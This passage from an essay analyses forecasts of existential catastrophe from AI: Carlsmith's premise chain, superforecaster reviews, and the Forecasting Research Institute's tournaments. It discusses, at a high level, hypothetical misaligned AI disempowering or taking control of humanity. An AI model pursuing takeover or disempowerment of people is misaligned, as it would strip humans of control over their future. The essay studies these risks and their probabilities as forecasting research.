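Multiplying the probabilities of the six steps gives a figure that is too low by a factor of 17. Each step that happens is evidence that the world is careless, so the later steps should be given higher probabilities. Once the first step has happened, the second has an 82% chance, the third has 89%, and the rest have about 90%.

Each probability in Carlsmith's argument is conditional on the earlier premises being true. A perfect forecaster would allow for this, but doing so takes some imagination. By the fifth premise, a forecaster has to picture a world in which safe AI was much harder to build than dangerous AI, people used dangerous AI anyway, and it did a trillion dollars of damage. The companies and governments in that world are probably less competent than today's, so a forecaster who pictures today's institutions dealing with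 the problem will be too optimistic.

People also dislike giving very high probabilities, because it feels overconfident. If the right probability for each of six steps is 98%, the outcome has an 89% chance. A cautious forecaster who gives each step 85% will get 38%.

A chain can also miss disasters that happen without one of its steps. Carlsmith considered this when Bensinger raised the fallacy in 2021. He thought almost any takeover would involve his last three premises, so the most likely exceptions were to the premises about incentives and alignment difficulty. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or use one by accident. He doubted such cases made up more than half of the risk, and guessed they would add a percentage point or two to his estimate. He had also rewritten the argument with fewer premises as a check. When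 he varied the inputs between his low and high guesses, the total ranged from about 0.1% to 40%.

One forecaster replied that splitting up a question also helps, because people predicting world events tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, such as an altercation leading to a war, and going through the intermediate steps corrects for this. However, the longest chain this forecaster had used had four steps.

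Avoiding high probabilities makes the estimate from a chain of premises too low, but the same forecaster pointed out that listing many routes to disaster can lead to the opposite mistake. If you give six independent routes a 20% chance each, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 1 − 0.8⁶ = 74%. If each really deserves 5%, the answer is 26%. Someone who habitually gives unlikely events too much probability will therefore get too high a number from a list of routes.

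In a survey question about the fallacy, Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether their direct estimate of catastrophe differed much from the product of their six answers, and in which direction. The two figures were the same or nearly the same for thirteen of the twenty-one. Three gave a clearly higher direct estimate, including the two AI experts whose answers might be slips. One gave a lower direct estimate, 12% against a product of 16%. The rest gave ranges, alternatives or answers that Carlsmith had averaged, which prevents a proper comparison.

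These figures don't suggest that most of the superforecasters felt the chain had misled them. But many of the thirteen had probably just multiplied their probabilities, so their answers don't show what they would have said without seeing the six premises. In the final round, the group's overall answer was five times the product of its medians. Even if the fallacy explained all of that difference, correcting for it would only raise the estimate from 0.2% to 1%. Carlsmith got 5% from the same six premises, and Eli Lifland got 30% in his review. Since they all used the same number of steps, most of the disagreement must come from the probabilities they assigned.

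### Does catastrophe or survival need more luck?

Nate Soares, who led MIRI, reviewed the report before the superforecasters did and put the risk at over 77%. He used only three steps: 85% that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, 95% that alignment would be difficult in roughly Carlsmith's sense, and 95% that catastrophe would follow.

Carlsmith's argument is conjunctive, meaning that catastrophe requires every premise to be true. Soares argued that this was backwards, because many things have to go right for humanity to survive. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose survival requires that somebody works out how to align advanced AI, every leading developer uses the method, and governments stop everyone else from building dangerous systems. If each has a 60% chance given the ones before it, humanity's chance of survival is 0.6³, or about 22%.

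The two structures are logically equivalent, because if a catastrophe requires all six things to happen, preventing any one of them is enough for survival. A consistent forecaster would get the same answer from both, but real people often don't. Forecasters can check their consistency by estimating the probability of catastrophe through one chain and of survival through the other, then seeing whether the two add up to 100%. If someone got 5% for catastrophe and 22% for survival, the total would fall 73 percentage points short, so at least one of the estimates would be badly wrong.

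Soares also rejected a low probability of disempowerment because he thought only a narrow range of abilities would let a misaligned system do a trillion dollars of damage and still be stopped. He expected governments to respond badly even if they were warned. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expected other AI systems to help contain the problem. This disagreement about what would happen after a serious failure is the largest crux between Carlsmith and the superforecasters, and it has little to do with how the probabilities are multiplied.

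Lifland objected to the way Carlsmith's questions direct attention. He compared the future to a board game in which a player aims for a strong position from which victory is likely. In his view, people should ask how humanity could get to a state where catastrophe is very unlikely, and then how likely it is to get there. Carlsmith's premises instead ask how likely things are to go wrong, and Lifland thought this encouraged readers to think about one AI system or one group of systems and forget how many developers there might be. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of releasing a system that disempowers humanity, the chance that at least one does so is:

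1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

A reader who was thinking of a typical developer might say 10%.

Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether humanity reaches a state in which nobody releases such a system, and that he could have emphasised this more. But he thought asking about good futures in general would bring in too many other subjects, such as people misusing aligned AI, or futures that are mediocre but not catastrophic. Lifland answered that one could still ask which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe, without asking whether they were the best possible.

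Optimists can build chains as well. One essay on the EA Forum listed several things that might prevent doom. It gave a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents, a 70% chance that ordinary training produces alignment, a 70% chance that better methods work if ordinary training doesn't, and a 60% chance that people shut AI down after a near miss. For doom to happen, all of these have to fail:

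0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 3.2%

But if ordinary training fails, alignment is probably harder than the writer thought, and the better methods are more likely to fail too. Lowering the chance that better methods work from 70% to 40%, and the chance of a shutdown from 60% to 40%, would triple the result to 9.7%. The writer may have already allowed for this, though giving the same 70% to ordinary training and to the better methods raises some doubt.

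### Whether anyone had debunked long chains

In his 2023 post, Nuño Sempere gave two possible explanations for why a multi-step estimate like Carlsmith's might come out lower than people's overall impression of the risk. The method may be biased, or the outcome may really require several things to happen. He thought the principled response was to give each explanation some probability, and he felt uneasy about people who considered only the first. As an example of the second, a large AI catastrophe and human extinction following from it seemed to him to be distinct steps that a forecaster should model separately. On the whole, he thought AI risk depended more on several things all happening than on any one of several things happening.

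He also felt social pressure to treat the matter as closed. People around him seemed to think that Soares had "debunked" conjunctive reasoning in a blog post, and that Sempere should simply accept this. Bensinger suggested in reply that they might be running together four claims:

1. I find Soares's arguments for disjunctiveness compelling, so my estimate of doom is fairly high.
2. Soares has proved that AI risk isn't conjunctive, and no reasonable person could disagree.
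3. Soares and Yudkowsky have shown that reasoning in multiple stages isn't reliable in general.
4. It's unreasonable to treat anything as conjunctive, so there's no need to look at how AI risk actually works.

Bensinger accepted claims 1 and 3 and rejected 2 and 4. He said that if Sempere's friends were promoting 2 and 4, Sempere deserved credit for resisting them. This was a substantial concession, because it means critics cannot dismiss a low estimate merely because it came from a chain. They have to find a step with the wrong probability, a correlation the forecaster ignored, or a route to disaster that the chain leaves out.

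Bensinger had argued differently when Carlsmith first presented his 5% estimate. He objected that it amounted to 95% confidence that there would be no such catastrophe, which seemed "an awful lot of confidence" to him. If catastrophe really was coming, he thought, a careful study shouldn't end up 94% or 95% sure that it wasn't. Carlsmith replied that he took the worry seriously but that it had little force on its own. Bensinger acknowledged that careful study can leave someone 95% sure that a true claim is false if the claim is conjunctive enough. For example, if an urn contains balls of seventeen colours, you should expect not to draw a magenta one, even if you then draw one.

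### A skeptic's chain of ten steps

People who doubt that AI will soon transform the world sometimes use even longer chains. In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, who worked at OpenAI, published an essay called *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. By this they meant AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They gave the following probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded:

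| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| They invent cheap, good robots and make them in large numbers | 60% |
| They massively expand the supply of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't | 90% |
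| Wars don't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% |

These probabilities multiply to 0.4%. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 12%, thirty times as high, though they were probably using a less demanding definition of AGI.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew that the steps were correlated, so they asked for conditional probabilities. But their estimates for the later steps probably aren't high enough to reflect the earlier ones. In a world that already has cheap AI able to learn faster than people, engineers can use that AI to design robots, and investors have an enormous incentive to pay for chips and power stations. Suppose the probability in such a world is 90% for robots and 80% for chips. The probabilities of the last seven steps then multiply to 27%, compared with 10% using the essay's own numbers.

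The five obstacles at the end of the list also lower the estimate considerably, leaving only a 38% chance of avoiding derailment. But a war or pandemic that delays progress by two years prevents transformative AGI by 2043 only if it would otherwise have arrived in 2042 or 2043. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 should therefore give such delays much less weight than someone who expects it in 2043.

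The essay's early steps look much more likely now than they did in 2023. AI agents carry out long software projects, often for far less than hiring a person would cost, so 60% for the algorithms and 16% for the cost seem too low for work done on a computer. The essay's definition also includes physical work, and the lack of cheap, capable robots is still an obstacle. Raising the first three steps to certainty and leaving the rest unchanged would bring the overall estimate to only 10%, so recent progress alone doesn't refute the essay. But the estimate of below 1% depended on nearly all ten judgments being about right, and several already look too pessimistic about the technology.

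If long chains are a reason to distrust an argument for catastrophe, they are also a reason to distrust this argument. Sempere's worry about imperfect concepts applies too, because "human-equivalent work" may be a poor measure of systems that are much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others.

### Why Carlsmith moved only a little

Carlsmith said the results had changed his mind somewhat, but not heavily, and gave three main reasons why they hadn't changed it more. The written arguments in the reviews he had read so far hadn't moved him much. He was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters' numbers on long-range questions, where their record is less proven, without arguments he found persuasive. And he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did.

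The third reason is good as far as it goes, but Carlsmith also saw its limit. If he would have become more worried when superforecasters gave high numbers, he had to become at least a little less worried when they gave low ones. For example, suppose his estimate was 10% and he thought there was a 70% chance that the superforecasters would come out lower than him. If a higher result would have raised his estimate to 16%, then a lower result should reduce it to about 7.4%, so that the two possibilities average out to 10%:

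0.3 × 16% + 0.7 × 7.4% = 10%

Carlsmith hadn't written down a prediction of the superforecasters' estimates, but he believed he would have considered it more likely that they would be lower than his. The more he had expected lower estimates, the less he needed to change his own when he saw them.

His first reason is less convincing, and he gave the best objection to it himself. He suspected that forecasters disagree less about which considerations matter than about how much weight to give each one. Skill at weighing considerations may be what makes a superforecaster good, and it might hardly show in a written review. Two people could then write nearly the same page about warning signs and government responses, with one concluding 5% and the other 40%, and neither offering a new argument.

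Carlsmith was even less inclined to defer to the superforecasters on the sixth premise. Whether a future run by AI systems would be an existential catastrophe depends largely on what makes a future good, and a record of predicting elections is little evidence of good judgment about that. The first five premises alone multiply to 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters, so they still differed by a factor of ten on whether humans would permanently lose power. Carlsmith's estimate had risen above 10% by the time the reviews appeared, so the real gap was wider than the 5% and 1% in his comparison.

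Carlsmith compared this question with another he hadn't resolved, which was how much to learn from the fact that financial markets and most academic economists don't expect AI to cause explosive economic growth. All of this outside evidence had made him somewhat more skeptical of his own analysis. He said the superforecasters generally gave lower numbers than he did "even after engaging in some depth with the arguments". A participant in the larger 2022 tournament replied that most superforecasters there hadn't engaged in any depth.

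The post drew few comments on the EA Forum. One reader thought it deserved far more attention because it was a mostly outside check on what the big effective altruist organisations considered the best use of the movement's resources. The reader acknowledged that some of the superforecasters might be effective altruists themselves.

The reviews came up again in a later argument about whether anyone should defer to superforecasters on AI. A critic who thought their views deserved almost no weight urged people to talk to superforecasters and see whether their reasoning made technical sense. Somebody pointed out that Good Judgment had already published seventeen reviews. The critic looked at the summary on high-impact failures and called part of it "obviously crazy". Another participant thought the critic's general approach was partly circular, since he was using his own beliefs about AI to dismiss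 people who disagreed with them. The critic replied that judging someone's arguments for yourself is a good way to decide whether to defer to them. He was right, but one bad argument in a summary of many people's comments is weak grounds for ignoring all of those people, especially since they rated alignment as harder than Carlsmith did.

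## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which put superforecasters and experts on the same teams and paid them to persuade each other. The project was larger than Good Judgment's review of Carlsmith's argument that same year, in which the reviewers worked mostly among themselves. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI comes from the tournament.

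The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts in subjects including AI, biological risks, nuclear war and climate change. The institute and Rose Hadshar mistakenly reversed these two numbers in a post about the AI results. Eighty-eight superforecasters answered the question about AI extinction, so there must have been more than 80.

The idea came from Philip Tetlock and Ezra Karger, an economist and research director at the institute. Karger explained their reasons in a podcast interview for 80,000 Hours, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When Covid struck, some people claimed to have seen such a catastrophe coming, but he and Tetlock found no systematic survey of what people expected from such risks. Many writers quoted the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord,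 though these were one person's opinion.

### Four stages and three kinds of reward

The participants forecast in four stages:

1. Everyone made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and they revised their forecasts after discussion.
3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the members debated and revised again.
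4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made its final changes.

The organisers spent about six months defining the tournament's 59 questions. Everyone had to forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. "Extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive, and "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years. Participants also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-term questions. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023).

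The institute set money aside to pay participants for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2030. Participants also voted for the teammates whose comments and explanations had helped them most, and the winners got cash prizes. Few people will work harder today for a small payment in 2100, so for the long-term questions the institute used reciprocal scoring, a method whose value Karger and colleagues had discussed earlier that year. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The closer those predictions were, the better they scored.

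This method relies on the group being sensible. If you expect a group to get close to the truth, your best guess at its answer is also your best guess at the truth, so you have a reason to think hard about the question. Karger and his collaborators had tried the method on 1,500 members of the public with short-term questions. They paid one third for accuracy and another third for predicting superforecasters' answers, and offered the rest no incentive. The two groups with incentives did about equally well, and both beat the group without one. But nobody knows whether superforecasters' opinions about 2100 are close enough to the truth for the method to work on such long-term questions.

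The experts weren't a representative sample. About 500 people applied, and research assistants checked who counted as an expert. Karger called the group a convenience sample, and said some of the experts were younger and closer to effective altruism than one might expect. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so comparing the two groups partly means comparing people inside the movement with people outside it.

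### The forecasts

These are the medians. About 30 AI experts answered the AI questions, while the last two rows include experts on every subject.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
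| AI causes a catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% |

The superforecasters placed more than 90% of their estimated risk of extinction from AI after 2050, compared with a little over 60% for the experts.

Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where there is data to start from, at about 0.004%. The experts' estimates were about seven times as high as the other group's for extinction through nuclear war and about eight times as high for extinction through AI. In percentage points, the gap was largest for AI. People who worried more about one risk also tended to worry more about the others, so part of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is in general.

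Forecasters who gave low estimates of AI risk still wanted people to work on it. The institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share. But in the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second when asked how to spend $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on such risks. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin. For a donor in the movement, the groups' views on where extra money should go may matter more than the gap between their estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

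### Why the superforecasters gave low numbers

Each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments, and Hadshar collected the main ones. By then the teams included both superforecasters and experts, so the summaries often don't show which group a particular point came from.

Perhaps the most common argument against extinction was that killing almost everyone is extremely difficult. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, and that uncontacted tribes have about ten thousand members, twice the number needed to avoid "extinction" under the tournament's rules. Another argued that an AI would have as little reason to hunt down villagers in Papua New Guinea as humans have to exterminate raccoons, which are no threat to them.

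The more worried forecasters answered that an AI might kill people as a side effect. It could remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal corroding, cool the planet to suit its computers, or turn the Earth's matter into more computing hardware. Any of these would kill people in the Sahara along with everyone else. This is a good answer to the raccoon argument, but it assumes an AI powerful enough to remake the planet. Someone who doubts that such an AI will exist this century can reasonably ignore it.

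The difficulty of killing everyone also explains surprisingly little of the gap between the two groups. Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe gives a rough idea of how likely each group thought it was that an AI catastrophe would finish humanity off:

- superforecasters: 0.38 / 2.13 = 18%
- AI experts: 3 / 12 = 25%

These answers are fairly close. If the superforecasters had used 25%, their extinction estimate would have risen only to 0.53%. The groups mainly disagreed about whether AI would cause a catastrophe.

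The superforecasters' side expected people to have time to react. They argued that an AI that wanted to kill everyone would first have to take control of chip supplies, mines and robot factories, and one team expected the armed forces of several nuclear powers to try to stop it. Others thought that governments would regulate AI successfully, that the obvious risk would keep people from letting it run critical systems, and that AI could strengthen defences as well as attacks. The other side replied that people would hand over critical systems because AI would run them more efficiently, that AI might improve itself too quickly for anyone to respond, and that a single careless developer would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

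Forecasters also argued from past experience. AI enthusiasts had often predicted human-level AI too early, and some forecasters expected that progress would need new breakthroughs, which are hard to date. Disasters on this scale are rare, so one team started from a very low base rate. Forecasters on the other side noted that AI had recently beaten expert predictions. GPT-3 could do simple arithmetic that nobody had programmed into it. The base rate is the weaker argument for a low estimate, since humanity's survival so far shows little about a new technology.

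The superforecasters and AI experts disagreed far more about what advanced AI would do to the world than about when it would arrive, so expectations of slow progress weren't the main reason for the low estimates. The median superforecaster expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2060, and the median AI expert expected one by 2046. Both groups also expected AI to write several New York Times bestsellers by the middle of the century. But the AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2–3%.

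After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Among the superforecasters who replied, the estimated chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Among the AI experts it rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' estimate. The superforecasters' increase may be partly due to a change in the question, which was originally about extinction caused by AI but now covered human extinction from any cause. Superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1% without assuming AGI.

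### Four months of debate

Before any discussion, the superforecasters put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.5%, and the AI experts put it at 6%. By the end of the tournament, their estimates had fallen to 0.38% and 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with twelve times at the start.

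Karger was reluctant to read much into this. The change was statistically significant if one treats the forecasts as independent, but the participants had been talking to each other, and news about AI safety may also have reassured the experts. Changes over time are also harder to interpret because 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. The journal version of the results, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views.

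That description is fair for the superforecasters but less so for the experts, whose median estimate halved. The superforecasters were slightly less worried after months with people who believed the case for AI risk. This counts against the idea that they gave their estimates because they didn't know the case, but only if they had really heard it by then, and several participants doubted that they had.

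Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest another explanation for the lack of movement. People may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially on questions so distant that they would never be proved wrong. As support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the next few years. However, someone who honestly expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s would also forecast little change by 2024 and extreme outcomes later.

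Some arguments did change people's minds. An expert who took part recalled persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates by mentioning things they hadn't considered and clearing up misreadings of the questions. The superforecaster Peter McCluskey wrote in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) that his most surprising change came when someone pointed out that an alien invasion would count as a natural cause of extinction. He raised his estimate for natural causes from 0.01% to 2%.

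### Predicting what other people think

Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction and catastrophe from every source. Hadshar compares everyone with the fifth of each group that scored best at this:

| AI risk by 2100 | All superforecasters | Best 16 at predicting others | All AI experts | Best 5 at predicting others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
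| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |

If people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also better at forecasting, this is a reason to trust the low numbers. Some evidence suggests that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-term questions, but there is none yet for long-term ones.

Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation, which is that people often assume others think roughly as they do. A superforecaster who assumes this and puts AI extinction at 0.4% will predict the superforecasters' median almost perfectly, while one who puts it at 20% will do badly, whichever of them is right about AI. This fits the journal article's finding that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the best predictors' own estimates were well below the median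 of either group. If they had just assumed that everyone agreed with them, they would have guessed too low.

The superforecasters also had an advantage in this contest. They predicted other superforecasters' answers better than the experts did, but the two groups predicted experts' answers equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so they may have already known what the others thought. That doesn't explain why the best predictors among the AI experts were also less worried, but there were only five of them.

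### Extinction and losing control

The tournament's questions were about people dying, not about AI taking control. If AI systems ruled the world permanently but killed fewer than 10% of people, the outcome would count as neither an extinction nor a catastrophe. A reader of the results asked why a tournament about existential risk had left this out, and someone familiar with the project guessed that deaths were easier to define.

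This choice lowers the figures, as some forecasters' reasoning shows. One team argued that AIs would probably want "to control and not destroy, because humans could be seen as a resource". That is a reason to think extinction unlikely, but AIs controlling humans would still be an AI takeover.

How much the choice lowers the estimates depends on how often a takeover would kill everyone. Ryan Greenblatt guessed 25%. If that is right, and AI could cause extinction only by taking over, the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction implies a 1.5% chance of takeover, and the experts' 3% implies 12%. A superforecaster who found the Sahara argument convincing might think that only one takeover in twenty would cause extinction, which would imply a 7.6% chance of takeover. But the superforecasters also put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 2.13%, so most of those takeovers would have to kill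 fewer than one person in ten. Superforecasters could hold that view, but nobody asked whether they did.

Even a takeover estimate of 1.5% or 7.6% would be far below Samotsvety's 25%, so the wording probably explains only part of the gap between the two groups of forecasters.

### Complaints from participants

McCluskey's account is the most detailed by a superforecaster, and he wasn't impressed by either side. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met, and he didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He suspected that when people changed their minds, it was often "the blind leading the blind". He saw only a small part of the tournament, though, because the organisers had split people into teams.

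Many of the superforecasters McCluskey talked to thought that recent AI progress was hype of the kind that had led to disappointment before. He had spent so much time among people who took AI seriously that he had almost forgotten that intelligent people held this view, and he wasn't ready to argue against it. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He did persuade one person who thought it was a mystery how an AI could understand causes, by pointing them to the work of computer scientist Judea Pearl. He guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different expectations of how powerful it would become this century.

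The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT's release, and AI has since become far more capable than people who dismissed it as hype could have expected. This is the best evidence that some superforecasters gave low estimates of the risk because they hadn't understood the subject. But that explanation doesn't fit all of them, since the median superforecaster expected advanced AI by 2060 and still thought extinction very unlikely.

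The debate was also spread over many questions. The organisers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He thought discussion had mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks, though it went on for nearly three months. Finding new comments also took a lot of clicking. Superforecasters kept answering questions for longer than experts did, which he thought put mild social pressure on the experts to agree.

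Other participants had similar complaints:

- One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then often waited more than a week for feedback, and by that time had forgotten the details.
- Another wanted to set up calls, because they could hardly remember a comment thread in which both people had learned something and changed their minds.
- Someone in a different team said that only about a third of its members joined the discussion, and that one of them believed humanity couldn't die out unless God decided to end the world. This person said the organisers had counted them as a superforecaster although they weren't really one.
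- A participant who put AI extinction at 22% had seen people give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. The results hardly changed this participant's estimate.

Such stories come from people who chose to write about the tournament, and others found the later discussions the best part. Karger, who had read many of the exchanges as they happened, thought some were excellent and others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He still thought the tournament got more engagement from experts and superforecasters than any earlier study of these risks. He also objected that critics can always say people should have spent more time. This is a fair reply to someone who would dismiss any result they dislike, but it doesn't do much to answer the complaint that participants' time was spread over too many questions, and Karger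 said he would ask fewer next time.

### Small numbers with nothing at stake

Another complaint was that forecasters had little reason to get the tiny probabilities right. Hadshar describes the results as the first public forecasts of AI extinction for which superforecasters had an incentive. But Karger said that the institute's report mainly uses people's own forecasts, while on long-term questions they were rewarded for predicting other people's. So forecasters had the same money at stake whether they put extinction at 0.38% or 38%. A reader analysed 163 people's forecasts of AI extinction and found that seven gave exactly zero, which no evidence could justify.

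McCluskey worried that rewards for matching other people would encourage groupthink and discourage forecasters from using evidence that is hard to explain. He thought the incentives were weak enough that wanting to be right, or dogmatism, might have mattered more. The only long-term incentive he could think of was fame. If someone rescored the forecasts in 2050 and he came in the top tenth, he might be one of about a dozen people with a proven record of forecasting 28 years ahead. He imagined this might persuade someone to revive him from cryonic suspension.

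A survey of the public suggests that people's estimates of small probabilities may not mean much. Several hundred people first gave median estimates of a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% from any cause, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' answers. The institute then asked again, showing them known low probabilities such as the chance of dying from a lightning strike, but no new argument about AI. The median for AI fell by a factor of about 600,000, to one in 30 million, and the median for any cause fell to one in 15 million.

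The second survey also used odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, so it's unclear which change mattered more. When Karger and his colleagues removed the smallest examples from the list, several people just picked the lowest number that remained. They may have wanted to say "very unlikely" without having a particular figure in mind. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, since experts had mostly thought about the risks before and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader replied that a much smaller effect could still be enormous. A drop by a factor of only 1,000 would turn the superforecasters' 0.38% into about 1 in 260,000.

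Participants had also seen a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. One reader suspected that the list had drawn the experts towards 5% and that superforecasters had been better at resisting it. The participant who answered 22% thought the list had instead held estimates down, because it made 10% look like the most pessimistic respectable answer and people didn't want to seem crazier than that. Both effects are plausible, and the results can't show which was stronger.

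### An outside check

Some readers took the tournament as a sign that the movement's estimates were too high. The superforecasters had access to the same surveys and reports as the experts and weren't convinced. One reader argued that extinction by AI would involve some kind of struggle between humanity and AI, so predicting it depends partly on knowledge of geopolitics and weapons, which people who build language models aren't experts in. Someone replied that everybody grows up reading about geopolitics and can compare a new crisis with old ones, whereas AI is technical and has few precedents, so generalists lose much of their usual advantage.

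The high dropout rate was another possible reason to discount the experts. Spending months debating existential risk with strangers is normal for a superforecaster but unusual for a professor. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) thought the experts who stayed might be unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone. The commenter suggested giving the participants personality tests and running the tournament with academics who don't study existential risk.

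Another commenter pointed out that not all good forecasters agree with the superforecasters. The blogger Scott Alexander had singled out Samotsvety and the Metaculus crowd, among others, for strong results in his 2023 forecasting contest, and both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that this was a tiny sample, and that they might have noticed it only because they were worried about AI themselves.

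### Which group deserves more weight

In Rodriguez and Harris's interview with Karger, Rodriguez, who conducted it, pressed him on whether to believe the superforecasters or the experts. She admitted that she had looked forward to the superforecasters' answers but began to trust the experts more when she saw that those answers were lower than her own, a reaction she was suspicious of.

Karger wouldn't choose a side. He saw reason to trust the superforecasters more if the future resembles the world in which they earned their records, and to give the experts more weight if AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier understand it. He also warned against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates. People may be bad at telling 1% from one in a million, in which case both estimates could be far too high. Or the most worried experts may have been too busy trying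 to prevent disasters to spend 50 hours forecasting them, in which case the experts' figure understates how worried experts are. The superforecasters' figure could overstate their group's concern, because three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong. Those three would presumably have given low numbers.

He advised trying both figures to see whether the decision changes. Clancy, who studied whether faster scientific progress is worth the extra danger it brings, used the forecasts of both groups and got very different results. Karger thought anyone in this position should be less confident in their conclusion. That is sensible, but a donor still has to decide where to give. Weighting the two groups' estimates of AI extinction equally gives 1.7% if one averages the probabilities and 1.1% if one averages the log odds, so a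 person who can't decide whom to trust could reasonably work with a risk of between 1% and 2%.

Karger didn't expect the short-term questions to settle the matter, and when the institute scored 38 of them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The complaint about shallow discussion was easier to test. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 skeptics and 11 people worried about AI for *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, this time to discuss only AI risk.

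## The 2023 debate between skeptics and concerned experts

When the tournament's results came out in July 2023, Scott Alexander suggested that the superforecasters hadn't changed their estimates because many participants had never really encountered the arguments for AI extinction and hadn't had long enough to absorb them. By then the Forecasting Research Institute had already run a follow-up study, which is the most direct test of that explanation so far. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the study's 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed.

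In the tournament, the skeptics had all put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and their reasoning had impressed the organisers or other participants. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of them, and others came from the wider effective altruism community. The organisers expected each of them to put the risk above 10%.

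The debate took place mostly on a private online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views, then looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. The skeptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century in history, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group had less to read and no similar sessions with prominent skeptics, so the study did more to fill gaps in the skeptics' knowledge.

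### Eight weeks, little movement

All participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. In this study, that meant extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
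|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

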